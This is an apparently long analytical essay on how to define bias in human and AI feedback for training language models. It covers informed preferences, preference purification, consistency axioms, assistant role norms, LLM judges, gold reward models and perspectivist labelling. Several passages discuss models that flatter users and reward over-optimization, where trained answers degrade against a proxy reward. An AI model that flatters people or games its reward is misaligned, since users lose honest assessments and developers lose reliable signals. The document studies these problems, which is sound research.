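Having the adviser live each life in turn doesn't obviously help. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post in which the writer Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument, distinguishes two versions. An adviser who remembers the earlier lives knows too much to live a later one as its owner would. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, they may reach conflicting verdicts and then need a rule for weighing them.

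Gwern replies that the argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard no moral theory could meet. One reader adds that if well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, we can call the lives incomparable. Norlin's answer, which is more useful for human feedback, is that Rosati's arguments count against theories that require *full* information, but not against a theory that requires only the information a person is capable of having. For example, an annotator comparing two answers about tax needs to know which one is wrong, which doesn't require having experienced other ways of life.

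A more modest requirement leaves us to decide when to stop giving people more information. Suppose the writer learns that the model praises everything, and now prefers the critical reply. They then learn that most first-time novelists who get harsh criticism this early give up, and they prefer the praise again. Both facts are relevant, so whoever decides which ones to mention strongly influences what the writer prefers "on reflection".

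Rosati also objects that the adviser may have no authority over the person. To understand how a tactless person's remarks hurt their friends, the adviser must empathise with those friends. But the tactless person may not care what such an adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like them to. Norlin replies that whether people would care is an empirical question. A related complaint is that the theory ignores our ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, addresses it by counting those ideals among a person's motives.

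Annotators face a mild version of the authority problem whenever a researcher corrects them. Someone who liked a simple explanation of vaccines might prefer a more technical one after taking a course in immunology. Their earlier choice was still reasonable given what they knew at the time.

Railton's adviser was supposed to handle such cases by adjusting the advice to the actual person, but Shemmer objects that the theory never explains how. An informed self who has learned to love expensive wine should presumably not recommend it to someone who can't taste the difference. If we explain this by saying the wine wouldn't be worth the price to that person, we are already relying on an idea of what is good for them. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent has the same problem, because a benevolent person tries to promote another's good.

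Another question is why we should idealise at all. *Against utilitarianism* quotes an argument by David Enoch (2005) about a watch. We keep a watch in good order because the time doesn't depend on what it shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a dying battery would be as accurate as any other. Similarly, if a person's approval makes a reply good, there seems to be no reason to correct that approval. If we correct it because informed approval is a better guide to some other quality, that quality is the real reference.

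I think this objection is strong against the general theory but weaker in the writer's case. The writer enjoyed the praise partly because they took it as evidence that the chapter was good. By their own standards, they were mistaken to value praise that carried no such evidence, so the correction is based on something they already wanted. Informed preference theories also have defenders in the wider debate. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) argues that these theories are more plausible than their critics maintain.

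### The rational agent inside the shell

Economists reached the same idea through a problem in welfare economics, which traditionally judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. This works only if those preferences are reasonably stable. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a well-known experiment in which they seemed unstable. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it back for the same amounts. Both groups were choosing whether to leave with the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the owners.

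At a price of $5, then, the typical chooser takes the money and the typical owner keeps the mug. Because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, we can safely assume that some of them would have chosen differently if the question had been put the other way.

Many behavioural economists respond by trying to work out what people would have chosen without errors, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This approach has the same attraction as in the writer's case, because it lets policy-makers steer people away from a choice while claiming to respect those people's own judgment.

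Infante and colleagues object that preference purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts how they are expressed. No economist believes this literally, but purification still assumes that someone who stopped making errors would have preferences that don't depend on context.

They doubt that assumption for three reasons. First, psychologists can explain why a prominent display sells more cake by showing how it directs attention, and calling one distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. Second, economists who purify preferences define errors as failures of correct reasoning but do not describe correct reasoning. Third, even perfect reasoning may leave two options unranked, in which case a person can choose differently on different days without error.

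Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the objection has limits. Some energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, and customers faced with complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. It is fair to call this a mistake because the prices can be ranked objectively, which is not true of a choice between a mug and $5.

Hausman replied that there is no inner agent and that purification doesn't need one. His example is Joe, who sometimes chooses cake over fruit in a cafeteria. Joe cares about his health and appearance in general, and deeply regrets his sugar binges. According to Hausman, these ordinary facts are enough to conclude that Joe would rather have the fruit.

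In a rejoinder, ‘On the Econ within’ (2016), Infante and colleagues describe Joe in more detail. He values his health, but also small pleasures. He thinks it is good to keep resolutions, but also that one can be a slave to them. In the cafeteria, hungry and facing the cake, he weighs all this up and chooses the cake. In front of the mirror, no longer hungry, he weighs it up again and regrets his choice. But if he had left his money at home and could afford only the fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. To side with the Joe in front of the mirror, we need a reason to think that he reasons better there, and Hausman hasn't given one. Asking Joe which version is his true self won't help either, since his answer may depend on whether he is in the cafeteria or in front of the mirror.

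The rejoinder seems right that regret alone proves little. It is less convincing when applied to Hausman's original Joe, who doesn't have this balanced view of eating cake. Some people regret their binges at every other moment of the day, and a theory on which the binge could never be a mistake would be hard to accept.

### Tidying up instead of peeling

A later defence of purification replaces the inner agent with a different idea of rationality. Infante and colleagues have in mind a process of correct reasoning, whereas the philosopher John Broome's structural rationality depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together. If I intend to catch a train, believe that I must leave now to catch it, and believe that leaving is up to me, then rationality requires me to intend to leave now. I meet that requirement whether I form the intention by careful thought, by luck or because a friend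 reminded me.

We can then define a person's purified preferences as those of the most similar possible person whose attitudes are consistent. Joe intends to stay healthy and believes this means choosing fruit, but he intends to choose cake. If we change that last intention, his attitudes are consistent, and his purified preference is for fruit. This definition requires no claim about hidden mechanisms in Joe's mind.

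But Joe would be just as consistent if he dropped the intention to stay healthy and kept his preference for cake. Each repair changes one attitude, so neither resulting Joe is obviously closer to the real one. The defence's reason for keeping the intention is the common belief that health is usually good for people. This is legitimate if preferences are only *evidence* of what is good for someone, because other evidence can then count too, but the reference no longer comes from Joe alone. The Joe in the rejoinder intends to be healthy most of the time and spontaneous now and then, so he has no inconsistency to repair.

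In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) sees a dilemma behind this exchange. If purified preferences are supposed to exist in people's minds already, every odd choice would be a case of weakness of will, which is implausible. If they are only what people *would* prefer under better conditions, they may have nothing to do with what people want now. For example, I might never want to read again if I already knew everything anyone has published, but that has no bearing on whether I should read today.

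Thoma's solution is to start from the person's actual ends and correct only the reasoning that leads from those ends to a choice. This fits the writer's case well, because the end was to write a good novel and the mistake was to think that automatic praise would help.

### What does the mug's owner really prefer?

The positions give different answers when the choice is between the mug and $5. One method of purification, which Thoma attributes to Bleichrodt and colleagues (2001), treats the extra weight that people give to losses as a bias and removes it. The owner's reluctance to part with the mug would then be the error, and the true preference would be closer to that of the chooser, who takes the money. Hausman's approach would need a settled concern that bears on the choice, such as a wish to own fewer things. On the structural account, the two choices are inconsistent, but changing either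 one would fix that, and there is no common belief about mugs to determine which one should change.

Infante and colleagues see no general reason to expect a true preference here. It seems irrational to double one's valuation because the wording changed, but this doesn't make $7.12 too high or $3.12 too low. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give a fourth answer. They discard only choices that are clearly mistakes, and count one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. At $5, people choose the mug under one framing and the money under the other, so it is indeterminate which is better for them. Thoma defends this method, and it seems the most honest way to treat the mug case, although it will often leave a developer with no answer.

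If people construct such preferences while answering, what we measure depends partly on the question. Infante and colleagues discuss cases of *preference reversal*, in which people choose one option when they see two together but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately. Choosing and valuing seem to involve different mental operations, and neither is obviously the biased way to ask. An annotator might likewise choose a concise answer over a warmer, longer one in a side-by-side comparison, where the padding is easy to see, but give the longer one a higher score when rating each alone. A reward model trained on the comparisons will then favour concise answers, and one trained on the ratings will favour warm ones. To call either model biased, we would need a reason to treat one task as the standard.

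We might choose the annotation task that most resembles how people will use the answers. Most users see one answer at a time, which favours separate ratings. But this argument is based on what the feedback is for rather than on the annotators' preferences.

Some judgments are more settled than the value of a mug. If the annotator chose an answer because they thought its dates were correct, and the dates are wrong, they made a mistake in either format. An independent fact settles such cases, as it does with the energy tariffs.

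### Flattery as a test case

By this standard, approval of flattery is biased only if the person would withdraw it after seeing through the flattery. A writer who took the praise to mean that their chapter was brilliant will probably withdraw their approval on learning that the praise was automatic. But another writer may have wanted encouragement to keep going and never mistaken the praise for an assessment. That writer has no reason to withdraw their approval, so it isn't biased by this standard, even if every editor would call the reply useless.

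Others will be more like Joe, preferring praise on evenings when the writing has gone badly and criticism the next morning. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Today's hunger is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack. But we can't tell from this whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice, or from a writer's low mood whether praise or criticism was the right reply.

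A researcher could estimate how much approval of flattery would survive reflection by correcting people's misconceptions and asking them again. Suppose 100 users each see a flattering and a candid reply, and 80 choose the flattering one. The researcher then tells all 100 that the model would have praised anything. Forty of the 80 switch to the candid reply, and 5 of the other 20 switch to the flattering one. Support for flattery falls from 80 to 45 percent, which suggests a bias of 35 percentage points.

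But people often change their answers when asked twice, even if they have learned nothing in between. Suppose a control group answers again without the correction, and 12 of the 80 who preferred flattery and 5 of the other 20 switch. Support for flattery in that group falls to 73 percent, so the correction accounts for only 28 points of the 35-point drop among people who received it. Without a control group, the researcher would count ordinary inconsistency as reflection.

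The second answer can also be biased. Few people like to admit that they enjoy flattery, and a researcher who has just pointed it out has made clear which answer looks more mature. Someone may say they prefer candour and then go back to the flattering model. We could observe which model they use, but that would be another choice in another context, and we would again have to decide whether to trust it.

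Corrections also have to be accurate, because a wrong one may lead people to withdraw good judgments and keep bad ones. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved answers with invented evidence after three minutes with a long passage. They would presumably withdraw many of those approvals if someone showed them the relevant lines, but that person has to know which lines are relevant. For factual errors, then, the reflective reference relies on something like an answer key and adds the person's own view of how much the error matters.

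The hardest cases are those in which flattery changes the person doing the reflecting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats informed preferences as only a partial solution for this reason. They work well when people change their minds because they have learned something. But preferences also drift and adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings, and the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. A writer praised daily for a year may come to find any criticism unbearable. If asked, they would still approve of the praise, although a year earlier that approval would have dismayed them. To call the approval biased, we have to decide whether the earlier or the later self should judge it.

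### Consistency rules set in advance

If it is hard to determine what people would prefer on reflection, we could use a rule instead. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, propose aligning AI with axioms that people agree on in advance, instead of with observed behaviour. They argue that people are better at stating rational principles than at following them.

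Their main example is transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. People often break this rule in experiments, although they accept it when asked. A well-known argument for the rule is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little each time to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and would end up with the original item and less money. Rodemann and colleagues think most violations happen because people lose track when there are many options, so an AI that copied the violations would copy that confusion.

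One simple proposal keeps cycles out of the final ranking. After each answer, the researcher works out what follows from it by transitivity and skips any question whose answer is already implied.

But when a method prevents cycles by inferring some preferences, the order of the questions can determine which option comes first. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its warmth. If the researcher asks about A and B and then about B and C, the method infers that A beats C, and A comes first. If the researcher starts with B and C and then asks about C and A, the method infers that B beats A, and B comes first. Starting with C and A and then asking about A and B puts C first. Each ranking is consistent, but each leaves out a different one of the annotator's preferences. As with Joe's cake, the axiom implies that at least one preference has to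 be dropped, but it doesn't determine which one.

Preferences can also be consistent and still favor flattery. A person who always prefers the more flattering of two replies will never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Rodemann and colleagues also offer some evidence that rules can work better than imitation. They compared two methods of choosing each next word in text from GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. The first scored higher on a measure of similarity to human writing (87.2 to 82.8 percent), and the second scored higher on a measure that rewards coherence and variety (89.7 to 82.2). Of the human evaluators, 66 percent preferred the second method's text for its coherence and about 60 percent for its fluency. This is a good reason not to assume that people like the most human-like text best. It is a weaker argument for using axioms as the reference, because the study used people's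 observed preferences to decide which measure was better.

### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more substantive standard, that an AI model should follow the norms of its social role. For a general-purpose model, this is the role of a good assistant. They think RLHF already trains models to do this in practice, whatever developers call it, because annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not which reply they personally want. A model can learn the standard from these choices, just as a trainee might learn what good service is by watching customers react. An annotator is then biased if their choices systematically depart from the standard, whether or not they would ever withdraw those choices.

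Flattery is easier to judge by the standard of a good assistant. A writer who has come to depend on praise, and would defend it on reflection, may still be getting bad assistance. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant understands that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and leaves room for those values to grow without manipulating them. It doesn't pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. It also considers other people, so it may refuse to help with harm, which addresses Gabriel's worry about a person who would still want to hurt someone after full reflection.

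The role doesn't settle everything, however. Suppose the writer says, "Just encourage me today." An assistant that respects autonomy would encourage them, while one that looks to their deeper aims might mention page nine. Both are recognisable ideals of good assistance, and editors disagree about which to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of norms, and think everyone with a stake should negotiate them. The reference would then be an agreement, like the accepted values that laboratories use to check their scales, and its authority would depend on who took part in the negotiation.

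Developers also have to find out whether a reply meets the agreed standard, and the suggested method is to train models on human judgments of good assistance. An annotator susceptible to flattery may sincerely judge the flattering reply more helpful. Asking "Which is the better assistance?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" could make some annotators more careful, but it won't help those who can't tell that the praise is empty.

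## Judgments by AI models as the reference

If annotators can't tell that praise is empty, an AI model might be able to. A developer can therefore use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. When its judgments are the reference, people who systematically disagree with them count as biased.

Models are much cheaper judges than people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early work on the method, used them because human preferences are costly to collect and open-ended questions have no reference answer that a simple program could check responses against. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84 percent of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge. The paper adds that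 models, unlike people, don't get tired.

The stronger argument is that a model may have more information than the annotators. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment had no time to read the whole passage, but a model can process all of it in seconds and may detect that a quotation isn't in it. In the 100-prompt example, a model with the correct facts would give the same result as an answer key, without anyone writing one.

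Consistency is a weaker argument for AI judges than it seems. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate the same answers ten times each, with some randomness in the models' word choice. Even the most stable judges gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and some gave it only 40 to 50 percent of the time. A developer can remove this variation by always taking the model's most probable score, but the judge will then repeat its mistakes just as reliably, like an annotator who always chooses the longer answer.

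### Written principles and gold rewards

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists several uses for AI judges' verdicts, including comparing models, training reward models and filtering synthetic training data. When the verdicts replace human preferences in training, developers call them AI feedback. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), for example, a judge ranks four responses to each prompt, and the rankings become the preference dataset.

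The best-known form of AI feedback is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. A model compares pairs of answers according to these principles, and developers use its choices to train a preference model that guides the rest of training. Because the principles are written down, outsiders can read them and object to them. But "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't specify whether answering a question about self-injury is more harmful than refusing. The model has to interpret the principle, and two models with the same principles can disagree, just as the three psychiatrists did with the same scoring guide.

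According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's outputs as ground truth or correct them by rules of thumb. Researchers who study over-optimization go further and define a model's scores as the truth. Over-optimization means training a model so hard against a reward model that its answers get worse. To observe it, researchers need to know the quality of more answers than they could pay people to rate. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's preferences, then optimized answers against the proxies. As the answers moved further from the original model's, their gold score first rose and then fell.

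Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much the amount of preference data matters. In their simplified theory, the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The most that training can gain over an average answer is

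gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K limits how far the trained model may drift from the original. The data term comes from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Training can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among them, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If 2pM rises from a thousand to a million, the limit from the data rises only from about 3.7 to 5.3 standard deviations. In the experiments, the gold score followed this pattern closely.

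A gold model is a good reference for measuring how a proxy departs from what it was trained to imitate, because the gold model can score every answer. But the gold model is correct only by definition. If it prefers long, confident answers, a proxy that learns this preference counts as accurate, and training that pads every answer counts as progress. This is easy to forget when reporting the results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes Gao and colleagues' finding as a growing gap between the proxy and "true reward", although the true reward was another model's score.

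### Who is biased by whose standard

Researchers more often use people as the reference and look for bias in the models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of AI-generated text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a model produce two versions of an answer, one with the feature exaggerated and one without. Three people chose between the versions, and the majority choice was the reference. On average, the reward models contradicted it in 39.4 percent of comparisons, and in over 50 percent for jargon and vagueness.

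Whether 39.4 percent is a lot depends on how often another person would contradict the same majority. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the plain version in every pair. The majority of three people will sometimes prefer the other version by chance, and a fourth person will contradict the majority in about 39 percent of comparisons, which would make that person look as biased as the reward models.

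A better sign of bias is that the models' disagreements with people lean in one direction. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how often models and people chose the exaggerated version, and the reward models' rate differed from people's by 20.5 percentage points on average. Ordinary disagreement between individuals would mostly cancel out in such a comparison. The tendency also varies by type of model. General-purpose LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

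The models seem to have learned part of this from the people who annotated the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, these annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. So a reward model that scores jargon higher differs from the people in the experiment because it exaggerates the annotators' mild preference.

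Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with additional pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The retrained models contradicted the human majority less often overall (32.5 percent of the time, down from 39.4), but more often on lists (17.3 percent, up from 12.6) and flattery (44.4 percent, up from 40.6). The measurement used the human majority as its reference, while the new training pairs treated the feature as a fault regardless of what the majority preferred. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so training the models to penalize lists made them agree with people less.

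*Judging the Judges* (2026) explicitly uses human preference as the standard, defining bias as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share". Two people and five AI judges compared 30 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair formatted in markdown (headings, bold text and lists) and the other written in plain prose. The people preferred markdown in 57 percent of their verdicts, and four of the AI judges preferred it almost every time. By this definition those four are biased, but the fifth, GPT-4o, isn't, because its preference for markdown was close to the human one.

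In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) use a model's scores as the reference for criticizing people's ratings. They had 162 participants each work with one of six models on three tasks, such as drafting a job application message and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each participant read a page that presented the model accurately, as a more capable model, or as a less capable one. GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric. Changes in participants' impressions of their model were almost unrelated to these scores (standardized effects of −0.01 and 0.11 on two questionnaires), but clearly related to whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50). Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself.

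This reference is weak. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.301 with those of human raters, who agreed no better with one another (0.298). For work done with GPT models, the correlation was 0.179, which could be due to chance. Noise in a score pulls its correlation with everything else toward zero, so noise in GPT-5's scores may have hidden some of the relation between quality and impressions. But the scores weren't only noise, since they rose with the capability of the model participants had used.

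One result doesn't depend on GPT-5. After the three tasks, participants who had read an inflated description of their model still rated it higher than those who had read a deflated one, even though the design gave the first group weaker models on average. Since the descriptions were assigned at random, they must have influenced the ratings. Calling this a bias assumes only that people's ratings of a model they have used shouldn't depend on what someone told them about it beforehand.

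*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that a gap between human and model judgments may reflect a bias in the model, a harmless difference, or a bias in the people. It recommends correcting models relative to human preferences if the goal is to match those preferences. A developer who wants correct answers instead may need a different correction.

### Nine judges against a hundred people

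A panel of several models can be a safer reference than one model if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer was the gold label.

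The judges tended to contradict the gold label on the same pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. Nine judges would count as nine votes if r were 0 and as one vote if r were 1. With r at 0.391, an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6 votes. The panel's majority matched the gold label on 72.0 percent of pairs, barely more than the best single judge (71.8 percent). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Weighting the judges with the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent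 errors, lowered agreement with the gold label to 70.7 percent.

Agreement among the judges was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer contradicted the gold label on about 9 percent of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent.

These figures treat the most common human answer as correct. If most people made the same mistake and all nine models avoided it, the calculation would record nine shared errors. Mistakes in the human labels could therefore explain part of the correlation, but probably not all of it. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, a different test in which judges choose between two answers with fixed labels, it was worth 1.99.

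All nine judges contradicted the gold label on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the gold label. Across all 51, an average of 35% of annotators had given the panel's answer. For many of these pairs, the models gave the same answer as a large minority of annotators, and it isn't clear that either answer was wrong.

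The other 29 pairs are better evidence against the models, because at least half of the annotators agreed on an answer that no judge gave. In about half of the 51 pairs, the models called the pair a contradiction and people did not, although contradictions make up only 16.5 percent of the gold labels. The models and the people may be using different standards. In an invented example, "The bakery sold out of bread by nine" contradicts "A customer bought bread there at ten" if we assume that a sold-out bakery stays sold out. If the bakery might have baked more, the second sentence could be true or false.

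Counting more votes on either side can't settle such cases. A useful test would be to give people and models the same explicit rule about background assumptions and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, it was about the meaning of "contradiction". If it persists, experts could judge the pairs under that rule without knowing which side gave which answer.

When an answer key exists, researchers can check human scores against it before using them to evaluate models. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) did this for judgments of how likely two database entries are to describe the same thing. Two people scored the pairs without seeing the key, and gave true matches 7.9 points more than false ones on average, which makes their scores a credible reference for that task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) had a weaker reference, as it acknowledges. Experts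 scored only 15 of its 54 code samples, and a model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39, so for most samples the judge is compared with another model rather than with experts.

### Why a weaker judge saves little work

New models are the hardest to evaluate, because they may be better than any available judge. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) note in *JudgeBench* that as models improve, evaluating their responses requires stronger judges. A weaker judge used as the reference can mark an improvement as an error.

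Suppose a judge correctly answers 80 of 100 questions, each with two options. Model A is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. If we grade both models by the judge's answers, A gets 95 points because it also shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, while B shares only 5 and gets 85. The true scores are 85 for A and 95 for B, so grading by the judge's answers reverses their order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on two-option questions when every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models only roughly fit that condition, but a judge with 79 percent accuracy still ranked ten leading models badly out of order on MMLU.

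Even a judge that correctly grades 90 percent of a model's answers can overstate or understate the model's score by up to 10 points if its mistakes all go the same way. If it overstates one model's score and understates another's, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart.

The usual remedy is to combine many cheap verdicts from an AI judge with a few true labels. For example, a judge approves 80 percent of 10,000 answers. Experts check another 200, chosen at random, and approve 74 percent, while the judge approves 82 percent of the same 200. The judge is too generous by about 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72 percent. On average this method gives the right answer however biased the judge is, with the experts' verdicts as the reference.

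The remaining question is how many expert labels the judge saves. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, and the best weighting of the two sources, each expert label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. A perfect correlation would make one label worth infinitely many, and no correlation would save nothing. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this factor can't exceed 2. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 expert labels will still need at least 500, no matter how many verdicts the judge supplies.

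The two-option case shows why. Suppose a model and its judge are each wrong on 10 of 100 questions. The judge misgrades the model's answer whenever it is wrong itself. At best, its 10 mistakes all fall on questions the model got right, so it catches all 10 of the model's errors but also rejects 10 correct answers. Half of its rejections are then false, and the verdicts alone can't show which half. In this best case, ρ² is 0.44 and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. This factor approaches 2 as the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy.

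The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the expert-labeled questions are a random sample of all questions, and that the method gives an unbiased estimate. A slightly weaker version of the result holds when the judge gives graded scores. The limit does not apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model it judges, such as one that can run tests on a program or look up the answer. In experiments on MMLU and on open-ended questions, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones, which are the models developers least need help with.

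### When a judge seems to beat people

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons of how well AI judges and people agree with the human consensus are often unfair. Some studies appear to show that the judges agree with it better than people do, especially where people disagree. If true, this would be a good reason to let a model settle disputed cases.

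One dataset used by He and colleagues has 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe changes to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, on a scale from 0 to 4, and GPT-4 rated the same messages. The researchers called a message disputed if its human ratings were at least two points apart, and half of the messages were disputed. The table shows agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect).

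| Comparison | All messages | Disputed messages |
|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six people | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.78 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 scores higher than people in the first two rows, and by a wide margin on disputed messages, but its score measures agreement with a median, while theirs measures agreement with another individual. A median evens out individual slips and quirks, so it is easier to agree with. If any two raters have a correlation of 0.25, for instance, each will have a correlation of about 0.40 with the average of five others. A judge no better than a typical rater would then seem much better than the raters. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) suggests the same explanation for why its own judge agreed with averaged human scores more closely than the annotators agreed with one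 another.

The third row is the fair comparison, which He and colleagues call a matched human baseline. They treat each person in turn as the judge and compare that person's ratings with the median of everyone else's. Across all messages, GPT-4 now does slightly worse than people. On disputed messages it still leads by 0.06, but the difference is not statistically significant. When they compare GPT-4 directly with individual people, without a median, it has a small but significant lead on disputed messages, so some of its advantage there may be real.

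A second problem remains even with a matched baseline, because researchers pick out disputed items using the same ratings that they then test for agreement. If three people give a code summary three different scores, their agreement on it will be low even if one score was a slip that the rater wouldn't repeat. The selection doesn't lower the judge's agreement in this way, because the judge's scores played no part in it. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo was ahead of the matched baseline by 0.43 on content adequacy. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's position and used only the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. That person was ahead by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo in the same test.

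In all nine combinations of task and criterion that He and colleagues examined, the best judge from each original study fell below the matched baseline, although the gap for code readability could be due to chance. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better. This is good evidence that these judges can't yet replace another human rater on such tasks.

This comparison is weaker evidence that the judges are wrong, because the baseline rewards agreement with the panel. On summaries to which all three people gave the same content score, GPT-4-turbo's agreement was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python, while a held-out person scores 1 by construction. Some of the gap is probably due to mistakes by GPT-4-turbo, but a judge that caught an error all three people had missed would also score lower. Someone would have to compare the summary with the code to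 find out which had happened.

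## The full spread of human judgments as the reference

People who disagree about a code summary can settle the dispute by reading the code. But if seven people in ten call a joke harmless and three call it cruel, there may be nothing further to check. We can then use the whole 70 to 30 split as the reference instead of a single correct label. On this view, the three who call the joke cruel aren't biased, and it is a mistake to record only "harmless".

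Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that many questions never had a single gold label. Almost everyone agrees on whether a photograph shows a bird, but people agree much less on whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no in reply to "Everything ok?" Plank calls such plausible differences *human label variation* and avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all hold. Slips of attention count as errors, not variation. One study that Plank cites found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of its data.

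*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) defends a similar position called perspectivism. It objects that a majority vote presents the majority's opinion as objective, and that a model trained on it repeats that opinion to many users. In *weak* perspectivism, researchers collect many labels for each item but still combine them into one. In *strong* perspectivism, they keep all the labels through training and testing, so the spread of labels becomes the reference.

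One weak method collects at least 12 labels per item and discards the item unless the majority is statistically significant. For a yes/no question with 12 raters, at least 10 must agree. A question on which the public splits 70 to 30 would pass only about a quarter of the time, so the method discards most questions on which people differ.

Basile and colleagues extend their argument to medicine, where experts can disagree just as much. In one study, agreement on grading ovarian cancer slides was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The argument is weaker here because a split among pathologists doesn't make every grade they gave correct for the patient, though it is a good reason to tell a doctor that the diagnosis is uncertain.

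### Matching a 70 to 30 split

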